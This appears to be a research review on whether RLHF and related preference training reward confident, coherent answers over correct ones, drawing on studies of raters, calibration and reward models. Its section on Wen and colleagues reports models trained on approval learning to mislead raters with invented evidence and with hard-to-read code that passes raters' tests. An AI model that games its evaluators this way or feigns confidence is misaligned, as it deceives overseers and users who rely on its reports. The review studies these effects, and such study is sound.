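# Does preference training reward coherence over domain fit? Confident answers from chat models outside their competence

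## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Preference training is a stage in making chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer first trains a language model to predict text from a large body of writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it makes a poor assistant. Later, in preference training, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

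Raters, who compare the answers, can quickly see whether an answer reads well and sounds confident, but they have much more trouble seeing whether it gives the right fatigue limit for a steel shaft. Critics often argue that preference training therefore rewards coherent, confident answers whether or not they fit the field of the question, and that as a result chat models answer confidently where they know little. This criticism is plausible, and many writers treat it as settled, but it combines several claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

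### Two arguments for the claim

An informal version of the claim was already circulating in 2024. In a passage that Willison (2024) reposted, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model, which scores answers during RLHF, "just a vibe check". He objected that it gives high scores to answers that look good to people, whether or not they solve the problem.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives a fuller argument. It argues that raters pick the answer that seems more helpful, comprehensive and polished, and mark down answers that refuse, admit uncertainty or offer little. The reward model learns these preferences, and training against it produces a chat model that asserts by default. DeVilling calls this "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, which means speech made without concern for whether it is true, unlike a lie, which requires keeping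 track of the truth in order to hide it. DeVilling concludes that RLHF creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that a model gains nothing by moving towards the truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also links RLHF to indifference to truth, and counts empty rhetoric and weasel wording among the results.

The remark about gradients is too strong if taken literally, because any rater who spots an error and marks the answer down supplies a gradient towards truth. Elsewhere DeVilling claims only that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, and this more careful claim is worth testing.

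The other half of the claim concerns refusal. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) argues for small models that specialise in one field. Its case against general chat models is that they readily answer on any topic regardless of expertise, which it calls "unbounded competence". According to the paper, RLHF teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, but models do not systematically learn to refuse when they lack the knowledge to answer.

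Combining the two papers gives the strongest form of the claim, which is that preference training rewards confidence but not admissions of ignorance, and so produces models that answer confidently in fields where they have no basis for doing so.

Neither paper tests this claim. DeVilling describes *The Polite Liar* as conceptual, with examples meant to illustrate rather than evaluate. Leitão Filho and colleagues argue from citations and tested only their own model, a 37.5-million-parameter network trained only on beam calculations. When they asked it about history or literature, it produced repetitive text too incoherent to be mistaken for an answer. They did not test a general chat model for comparison.

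They also name a rival cause. In a base model, they write, "refusing to answer is rarely the most likely continuation", because internet text seldom shows people declining to answer. If so, models may have the habit of answering everything before preference training begins. Preference training also doesn't always push models towards answering. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, Lambert recalls chat models of 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Lambert blames the guidelines for the data as much as the training method. Developers could evidently teach a model to decline, even too often, so if they fail to teach it to decline when it doesn't know the answer, the reason remains unclear.

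### How preference training works

In preference training, raters and reward models reward answers, and the chat model changes in response. Evidence that training rewards confident answers therefore has to come from the raters and reward models. People often write loosely that chat models "reward" confident answers, which obscures where that evidence has to come from.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, from a base model in three steps, a recipe that Lambert treats as the foundation of the modern method. The first step, supervised fine-tuning, trained the base model on roughly 10,000 example answers, mostly by human writers, so that it learned to respond to questions. Next, raters compared pairs of answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their preferences. Finally, the chat model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers,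 and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the chat model towards higher-scoring answers.

The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its output replaced by a single number r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. For each pair, training minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores, falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. Lambert points out that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. A score therefore doesn't measure whether an answer is good in absolute terms. When both answers in a pair are wrong and the rater still picks one, the reward model learns from that choice as it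 would from any other.

The last step then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL( trained model ‖ starting model )

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model at the start of the step, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. The smaller β is, the further the model can move to increase its reward.

Suppose raters prefer the more assertive of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A reward model that fits them exactly scores the assertive answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The model that maximises the objective multiplies the starting odds of that answer by e^(0.41/β). With β at 1, even odds become 3 to 2, the same as the raters' ratio. With β at 0.1, they become about 58 to 1. Real training stops short of the exact maximum, but it can still turn a slight preference among raters into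 a strong habit in the model.

Preference training amplifies raters' preference for accuracy in the same way. If those raters also prefer the correct of two otherwise equal answers 80% of the time, correctness adds 1.39 points, and a hedged right answer scores comfortably above an assertive wrong one, assuming the two effects simply add. When raters cannot tell right from wrong, correctness adds nothing and tone determines which answer they prefer. This is the best reason to expect problems in unfamiliar fields, but it depends on what the raters know, and the claim is usually stated as if it depended on what the model knows.

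The reward is a proxy for the model's usefulness. According to Lambert, when training optimizes the reward too hard, the reward typically keeps climbing while usefulness rises, levels off and then falls.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective and uses the same kind of preference data, but Lambert explains that it doesn't need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the chat model directly, making the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model.

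Current recipes are longer. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then a short round of training on correctness rewards, which a model receives when an automatic checker marks its answer right. DeepSeek R1 was trained mainly on correctness rewards, with preference reward models brought back near the end. Lambert reports that several 2026 models were built by training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one model through distillation, in which a student model learns from its teachers' outputs. Nobody can tell from the finished assistant alone which of these stages made it overconfident.

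### Coherence and domain fit

Coherence means that an answer is internally consistent and reads smoothly, which a reader can judge without knowing whether the answer is true. Domain fit means that the answer uses facts and methods valid for the question's field, or states that the model has none.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, makes nearly the same distinction, between coherence and "grounding", the match between an explanation and the facts. To show that one can occur without the other, Chacón Sartori had a language model tune software in two settings and explain each change as it made it. In compiler optimisation, where the model saw only indirect hardware counts, 72% of its changes improved performance but only 41% of its explanations agreed with the measurements. In one run, the model proposed reducing cache misses to speed up a program.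 The program got slightly faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.17%. When the model tuned neural network training, where the relevant quantities are directly visible, the pattern reversed, with 90% of explanations agreeing with the measurements and 60% of changes improving performance.

The output format gave every explanation in both settings the same orderly structure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a coherent explanation can be right or wrong about its subject. It cannot support the paper's bolder claim that more coherent explanations are less grounded in some settings, because Chacón Sartori held coherence constant and did not measure it. The comparison also did not involve preference training.

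Domain fit is slightly broader than grounding because a reply can fit the domain without containing an explanation to check against the world. For example, "I have no reliable information on this alloy" may be the best-fitting reply available.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) models hallucination mathematically as a language model's choice between a truthful answer, which may be less fluent, and a false one that is fluent and confident. The paper assumes that reward models often score polish and confidence above accuracy, a premise it calls widely recognised. Because the language model has only these two options, fluency is confounded with falsehood. A test of the claim also needs fluent true answers and clumsy false ones to distinguish a reward for style from a failure to notice errors.

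### Three kinds of question beyond competence

A model can be out of its depth in quite different ways, and a good answer looks different in each.

Sometimes the field is familiar but a particular fact is missing, as in most of DeVilling's examples. When asked for the time in Tokyo, a commercial model without a clock replied that it was 3:47 PM, then withdrew the answer when the user objected. Its training data contained many sentences that give the time, so it could produce a plausible answer without access to the actual time. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know.

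Other questions have no valid answer, however much a model knows. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, includes questions that have no agreed answer, start from a false statement or leave out a necessary detail. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", and its grading instructions accept either a refusal or a reply that corrects the premise. DeVilling's other main example, code for a Python library that does not exist, also belongs here, but it is a weak one because the user called the library "hypothetical" and so arguably asked for some invention. The model's remark that the library is faster than the standard one is harder to excuse.

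The remaining case is a field absent from the preference data. A base model may have trained on thousands of pages about beam theory although no rater compared two answers about beams. The chat model may then be competent in the field, and only the reward model lacks training in it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, separates this change of domain from a change in the style of the answers. The difference matters for testing. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) explains that fresh examples from the same source show whether a reward model has learned that source's preferences, but only examples from elsewhere show whether its scores remain useful when the prompts and the style of answer change.

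The term "out-of-distribution" describes a question unlike the training data, but it is ambiguous unless we specify which model's training data we mean. A question about beams can be ordinary for the chat model but unlike the training data of the reward model that shaped it. The reverse also happens. For example, a question about a delivery can be routine for the reward model even though the chat model has no way to track the delivery.

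### Confidence and calibration

Overconfidence needs a measure. A model is well calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) sets out, one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

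ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, the model gives 60 at 90% confidence and gets 42 of those right (70%). It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%).

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

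The ECE is 0.12, and all of it comes from the answers at 90%.

If the same model attached 66% confidence to every one of the 100 answers, its ECE would be zero because 66 of them are right, but its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) states this caveat in general form. ECE also ignores direction. An underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one, so a study of overconfidence has to report the direction of the gap.

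The evidence also depends on which kind of confidence is measured. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it outputs, though users normally never see these probabilities. It can also state its confidence when asked, as in "I am 80% sure." Its prose can also sound certain or hedged, whether or not anyone asks how confident it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that such signals are not interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. In a comparison of 30 models, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence on each item was, on average, only weakly related to its internal probabilities.

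DeVilling builds much of the argument on this gap. A model could assign 70% confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and get 35 right, while phrasing every one as "The answer is X." It would be perfectly calibrated on those answers, with an ECE of zero, but a reader who trusted the phrasing would be wrong three times in ten. So a study of token probabilities can't confirm or refute a complaint about tone. Much of the disagreement over whether RLHF "makes models overconfident" comes from people measuring different things.

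### The claim in three parts

With these distinctions in place, the claim divides into three statements that researchers can test separately:

1. The reward favours coherence and confidence regardless of domain fit.
2. Training on that reward makes models overconfident.
3. The effect is worse on questions outside the model's competence.

A preference for confident answers among raters or reward models is not enough to establish the claim about the reward, because confident answers are often right and the preference may partly be for accuracy. Stronger evidence would come from experiments that vary either the tone or the facts while holding the other fixed, preferably both in fields the raters know and in fields they don't.

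Measuring the effect of preference training requires testing the same model on the same questions before and after that stage. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant gives weaker evidence, because the assistant has also had supervised fine-tuning, which may itself teach a confident tone. Preference training could also damage calibration even if no rater favoured confidence. The objective concentrates probability on high-scoring answers regardless of why they scored well, and this alone can raise token probabilities faster than accuracy.

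The statement about competence is the easiest to get wrong, because every model makes more mistakes on harder questions. If a model's tone stays the same while its accuracy drops from 90% to 40%, its overconfidence grows by 50 points, even if preference training had no effect. The relevant evidence is how much overconfidence preference training adds on familiar and on unfamiliar questions. Suppose that before preference training, a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 5 points on familiar questions and 20 on unfamiliar ones. If the gaps afterwards are 15 and 30, training has added the same ten points to both. If they are 15 and 50, it has added 10 points on familiar questions and 30 on unfamiliar ones, as the claim predicts.

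## What human raters reward

The reward in preference training comes from people who compare answers, and researchers can study their judgments without training a model. They can change an answer's tone and see whether raters judge it differently, or search existing preference data for the phrases in chosen and rejected answers. Tone affects raters a good deal. They seem to dislike hedging more than they like displays of certainty, which differs somewhat from how critics usually describe the effect.

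### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first asked which faults lower an answer's overall score. They collected 900 texts that summarised a news article, described a product or explained how to do something. Each text was either written by one of four chat models or taken from a dataset's reference texts. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, factual mistakes and refusal of a reasonable request. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standard they liked. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered that score.

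Refusals lowered raters' preference for a response most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material also lowered it, but by much less. These raters therefore encouraged models to be accurate, but discouraged refusals more strongly.

These crowdworkers penalised models for declining to summarise an article or explain a household task, which any competent assistant should do. The experiment had no questions that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, so it doesn't show how raters treat an honest "I don't know."

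It also gives little information about fluency, which could hardly affect the scores because only about one text in a hundred had a language error. Anyone testing whether raters reward coherence faces this difficulty. Chat models have written smooth prose for years, and raters can't use fluency to choose between two answers that both read well.

A check within the experiment showed that raters are poor at separating one fault from another. Hosking and colleagues inserted answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Being irrelevant did not make these answers less accurate, and annotators were instructed to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. They still marked the misplaced answers as less factual and more self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an impression of an answer as good or bad and then find errors to match.

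If a bad impression can produce errors that aren't there, a good one might hide errors that are. To test this, they put hidden instructions in front of the prompts. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another asked for a cautious, uncertain answer, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers, who never saw the instructions, marked errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate how many errors the answers really contained. Leaving out refusals, Hosking and colleagues report these shares of answers with a factual error:

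| Tone requested | Marked by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked fewer answers as wrong as the researchers found more errors. Assertive answers contained errors about twice as often as cautious ones, yet crowdworkers marked fewer than a third as many assertive answers as wrong. For each wrong answer that crowdworkers marked, the researchers found about two when the tone was cautious, five when the model had no instruction and eleven when the tone was assertive.

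Complex language apparently did not hide errors the way an authoritative tone did. Crowdworkers marked about the same share of simple and complex answers as wrong (5.1% and 4.4%), while the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones.

The table rests on small samples. Three hundred answers over five instructions leave about 60 for each, so the 24.6% and the 12.5% represent roughly fifteen and half a dozen wrong answers. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. More seriously, the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer statements that could be wrong. Still, it is hard to see how length alone would lead crowdworkers to report the fewest errors in the answers that contained the most.

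Assertive answers also scored better overall. The correlation between ratings of assertiveness and quality was 0.68, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Hosking and colleagues don't claim that assertiveness caused the higher scores, since people may see an answer as assertive because it is good.

"Human Feedback is not Gold Standard" presents only preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's commercial model Command 52B. But the two models differ in size and training recipe, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, so the comparison lacks a model trained without preference data. A proper test would start from equivalent base models, which the paper leaves to later work.

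In the same comparison, Command's answers could sound humbler and still earn the same scores, so raters do not require assertiveness. Llama 2 was also not assertive about everything by default. When asked how to make sloe gin, with no instruction on tone, it warned that the drink might be illegal or toxic and recommended commercially available alternatives.

### Raters mark down hedging

Hosking and colleagues studied tones they had requested, whereas Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined existing preference data. They searched four public datasets, including comparisons of answers and summaries from OpenAI and a collection from Anthropic, for strengtheners and weakeners. Strengtheners express certainty, as in "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." Weakeners, or hedges, express doubt, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." Given how confident chat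 models sound, the researchers expected to find more strengtheners in the answers that raters had chosen.

Strengtheners such as "I'm certain" appeared slightly less often in chosen answers (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%). Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with a strengthener. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with a strengthener. Raters evidently preferred answers that stated their content without either, and they liked hedges least.

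These preferences are weak. If we assume that the two answers in a pair never both hedged, raters chose the hedged answer about 47% of the time when only one answer hedged. By the formula given earlier, training with β at 0.1 could still turn even odds into odds of about 3 to 1 against the hedged answer. A reward model trained on these datasets did learn to penalise hedges.

In their audit, Zhou and colleagues counted phrases without checking whether the answers were correct. People and models both tend to hedge more when they know less, so some hedged answers presumably lost because they were worse. One of the datasets also appears from its title to be synthetic, so people may not have made all the choices in it. The audit is decent evidence that hedging and rejection are correlated, but weaker evidence that raters reject an answer because of the hedge.

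Another of their experiments helps explain why the absence of strengtheners shouldn't reassure anyone. They asked 25 people for the capitals of little-known countries, showed them only the opening words of a chatbot's answer, such as "I think it's", and had them choose between relying on the chatbot and looking the answer up. Participants relied on the chatbot about 90% of the time when it used strengtheners, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it hedged. They relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is (A)", about as often as on answers with strengtheners.

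Readers therefore take a statement with no marker of certainty or doubt as a confident one, so a rater who prefers plain answers prefers answers that sound sure. This reconciles the audit with Hosking and colleagues' results reasonably well, since an answer can sound authoritative without using words like "certain".

### A taste for familiar wording

Critics say that raters reward coherence as well as tone. The relevant idea is "typicality bias". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide to systems that act on a user's behalf, describes it as a systematic preference among human annotators for familiar, typical text over novel alternatives. The guide uses it to explain why models often give less varied answers after preference training. On this account, the loss of variety comes from the preference data and not purely from the training algorithm.

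The guide also gives a way around it, called verbalized sampling. A request for one joke about coffee gets the model's usual one, so the user asks for five, with a probability attached to each, and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The method needs no further training, which suggests that the model can still produce the less typical answers.

Raters who prefer typical text come close to rewarding fluency itself. Base models give high probability to wording that resembles their training text, and much of what feels familiar to a rater resembles it too. This preference makes jokes boring, but it could do more harm with technical questions, because an answer can be typical of the wrong field. Steels generally have a fatigue limit, a level of stress below which a part should survive any number of load cycles, but many aluminium alloys don't. An answer that confidently stated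 a fatigue limit for an aluminium bracket, in the wording textbooks use for steel, would read well to a rater who didn't know the difference.

However, familiar answers are often right, especially on subjects many people have written about. Raters' preference for typical text therefore counts as a reward for fluency only if they still prefer it when both answers are equally correct.

People can trust an answer because of its manner even when its content is plainly bad. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), written for Penn State University, describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar varied how conversational a chatbot was. People trusted the more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Sundar points to how a chatbot's replies address the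 user's particular question and so seem tailored. These users were deciding what to believe, not choosing between two answers. A conversational manner is also different from fluency or confidence, but raters bring the same habits to their job.

### What raters approve after a model trains on approval

Preference training indirectly optimises a model's text to exploit raters' weaknesses, which nobody had done to the text judged in these studies. The more worrying question is therefore how well people judge a model trained on human approval.

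*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared raters' verdicts on the same model before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves.

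For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models, one based on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts, and the other on people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question. For programming, they had too little preference data to train a reward model, so they imitated a rater. Raters in a pilot study mostly ran a few simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

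Approval rose by 9.4 points with the Chatbot Arena reward, 6.0 with the task-specific one and 14.3 in programming. Correctness hardly changed. The raters had become worse judges:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All verdicts mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
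| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they do not reflect a change in which questions it failed. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters were mistaken more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

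The reading answers changed much as critics of RLHF would predict. Before training, the model often argued badly for its wrong answers. In one case it defended choice A at first and choice B by the end, which any reader could catch. After training, its arguments were more coherent and its causal errors were subtler. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but some of the early inventions were nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later ones convinced people. One rater approved a wrong answer about academic publishing because of made-up statistics.

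The programs, by contrast, became less readable, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who could no longer follow a program tested it instead, and incorrect programs now passed their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but raters easily found its fault because the code was clearly laid out.

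Training on approval produces whatever passes the checks raters actually use, and coherence is only part of that. Raters with three minutes to judge a long passage check whether the argument is coherent and cites something, while raters judging a Python program try a few small inputs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness rather than rater approval, the trained model misled raters far less often.

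The experiment used models with about seven billion parameters, small even for 2024, and the programming reward used simulated human preferences instead of real ones. The raters also judged one answer at a time, whereas preference data come from comparisons. The bigger limitation for the claim about unfamiliar fields is that the raters were short of time rather than outside their field, and every rater could, in principle, have worked out the right answer from the material provided.

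### Would experts or more time help?

Some evidence suggests that hiring better raters would help. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but their pay covered less than three minutes of work per pair of answers. The researchers took more care and found nearly five times as many factual errors in ordinary answers. They also found more errors as assertiveness increased, so the tone does not seem to have misled them as it did the crowdworkers. They suggest that a selected pool of trained, well-motivated annotators would remove at least part of the bias.

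Wen and colleagues' raters, though, were better qualified than a random crowd. Most of those in the reading task described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and the programming raters were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. All of them earned more for correct verdicts, but the trained model's answers still fooled them. The study did not compare raters of different ability, so it does not show whether real specialists would have been fooled too.

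The paper's evidence on whether more time helps raters is mixed. The raters behind the task-specific reward had no time limit, yet training against that reward raised false approvals by 24.1 points, about as much as the 23.5 points with Chatbot Arena's hurried users. Giving raters more time to produce the training data evidently does not guarantee a model that is easy to judge, though this is a hint at most because the two datasets differ in many other ways. However, the benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people who also had no time limit. Together, they could answer questions on which one hurried reader did little better than chance.

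Harder material probably makes raters' judgments worse. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chat models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. The evaluators confused correctness with relevance, consistency and other criteria. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. The evaluation forms changed along with the tasks, so the researchers can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from people who don't have time to check everything.

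Warnings, verification tools and error checklists can also affect how people judge answers, and they are easier to provide than expertise. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people genuine and partly invented answers, with or without a warning about hallucination. The warning made people more discerning, since it lowered the perceived accuracy of the invented text but not of the genuine text. Liao and Sundar, according to McVerry, found that a verification tool made users more sceptical. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, people who had gone through a checklist of errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than other people's scores did.

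However, a checklist that tells raters to look for mistakes helps only if they can recognise them. The crowdworkers who missed about eleven-twelfths of the errors in assertive answers were filling in this kind of checklist at the time.

None of these researchers showed specialists and laypeople the same answers in different tones, which is the experiment the claim most needs. If tone swayed raters outside their own field but not those within it, that would be direct evidence of a link between confidence and domain fit. Without that experiment, the link rests on the inference that raters who can't check an answer judge it by its tone.

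### Confidence as a fair sign of knowledge

People are often confident because they know the answer, so a rater who can't check the facts can reasonably treat confidence as evidence that an answer is correct.

In chat models, too, confidence is some evidence that an answer is right. Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models from 2023 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They rightly call the confident answers' error rate alarming, but the 21-point gap is still useful to a rater who doesn't know the subject. Suppose a rater compares one confident answer with one hedged answer, and each is right or wrong independently at those rates. When only one is right, it is the confident one 71% of the time. A rater who always picked the confident answer would therefore label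 the preference data more accurately than one who ignored tone.

People can also learn from feedback how far to trust a chatbot's confident or hedged phrasing. In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues had 25 participants play 50 rounds of the capitals game with feedback after each. The chatbot sounded certain whenever it was right and hedged whenever it was wrong, and participants made the correct decision 97% of the time. For another 25 participants, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but confidently phrased. These participants made the correct decision 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% after the chatbot's phrasing became reliable. Participants who instead saw five correct answers phrased as doubtful recovered fully, to 98%.

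Raters seldom learn whether the answers they chose were right, so they have little reason to stop favoring confident ones. For example, someone who picks the more confident of two answers about a steel shaft will usually never find out whether the figure in it was correct.

The reply also assumes that a model's confidence tracks its knowledge, but preference training weakens that link. While the link holds, raters who reward a confident tone indirectly reward knowledge. But rewarding the tone means a model can gain by sounding sure about things it doesn't know, so the more training relies on the raters' rule of thumb, the less accurate it becomes. Hosking and colleagues broke the link with one hidden sentence, after which the answers that sounded most knowledgeable were wrong about twice as often as the cautious ones.

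## What reward models score

The reward model learns from raters' choices, so if raters judge partly by tone when they can't check the facts, it may learn to do the same. It may also learn to reward features the raters never preferred, because it can use anything in the text that predicts their choices. Researchers test for this by changing the question, the style or the facts and recording how the score changes.

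### Two parts of a reward

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split the reward for an answer y to a prompt x into two parts:

r(x, y) = prompt-free part(y) + prompt-related part(x, y)

The prompt-free part of the reward depends only on the answer. The prompt-related part depends on both the question and the answer, so a reward model needs it to score whether the answer addresses the question.

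Training doesn't require the reward model to learn the part of the score that depends on the prompt. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores in each pair, and most pairs contain answers that appear nowhere else in the data. The reward model can therefore widen the gaps by learning what chosen answers tend to have in common, without using the prompts.

Length is the simplest example. People usually prefer more detailed answers, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that these contain more words. If people choose the longer answer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens, as *RRM* (2024) notes. Scoring the longer answer 1.39 points higher in every pair would cut the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50 without using any information about the question or the facts.

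When the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one because of its form, the pair does little to train the reward model on content. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has size 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 when the answers tie and about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by three points. The gradient is much larger when the chosen answer has the worse form, so training does put some pressure on the reward model to use content, but this works only if the model can tell good content from bad.

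A toy example shows how the two combine. Suppose that

reward = style + 3 × fit

and that a fluent wrong answer has a style of 2, while a plain right answer has a style of 1. In a familiar field, the reward model can tell them apart, so fit is −1 for the wrong answer and +1 for the right one. In a field it cannot judge, fit is 0 for both.

| Field | Fluent wrong answer | Plain right answer | Probability of preferring the wrong answer |
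|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.01 |
| One it cannot judge | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.73 |

Style has the same weight in both fields, a third of the weight on fit. It decides the second comparison only because nothing else separates the answers. This suggests a conditional version of the claim, that style decides when the reward model lacks the information to score fit. Even a little information would be enough for the right answer to win here. If the reward model gave the right answer a fit of +0.2 and the wrong one −0.2, their total scores would be 1.6 and 1.4.

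A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how a reward model could put weight on form even if raters cared only about content. In the simulation, human preference depends only on content quality, but better content tends to be longer. The reward model is a simple regression on exact length and a noisy measure of content quality. It gives length a weight of about 0.53, although length has no effect on preference, because length carries information about content quality that the noisy measure misses. With a noiseless measure, that weight would be zero. The numbers are invented, so the simulation supports the mechanism but doesn't indicate how strong it is in real reward models.

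### What happens without the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether reward models use the question by taking it away. Their reward models had learned from maths solutions labelled right or wrong, not from human preferences. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. The researchers repeated the selection with the question removed, and again with a question from a different problem. These are the average accuracies over four maths benchmarks:

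| Model writing the solutions | No selection | Correct question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

With the stronger model, selection added only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose, and removing the question lowered the score by only 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that questions matter little and that reward models mainly assess coherence. With the weaker model, however, selection added 10.4 points. Removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points, and using a wrong question eliminated it.

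Changing the numbers in the question also shifted the scores, most of all on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, so the reward model does not ignore the question. A better explanation is that it can recover much of the question from the answer, because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in its problem. It can also spot an arithmetic slip without seeing the question. Scores changed most when the researchers removed the solution steps and left only the final answer, which makes sense if the reward model checks the steps.

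The paper therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its title suggests. These reward models rely heavily on a solution's internal consistency, but their scores also depend on whether it fits the question when the question is included. The models were never trained on human preferences, so raters' tastes can't explain the reliance on consistency.

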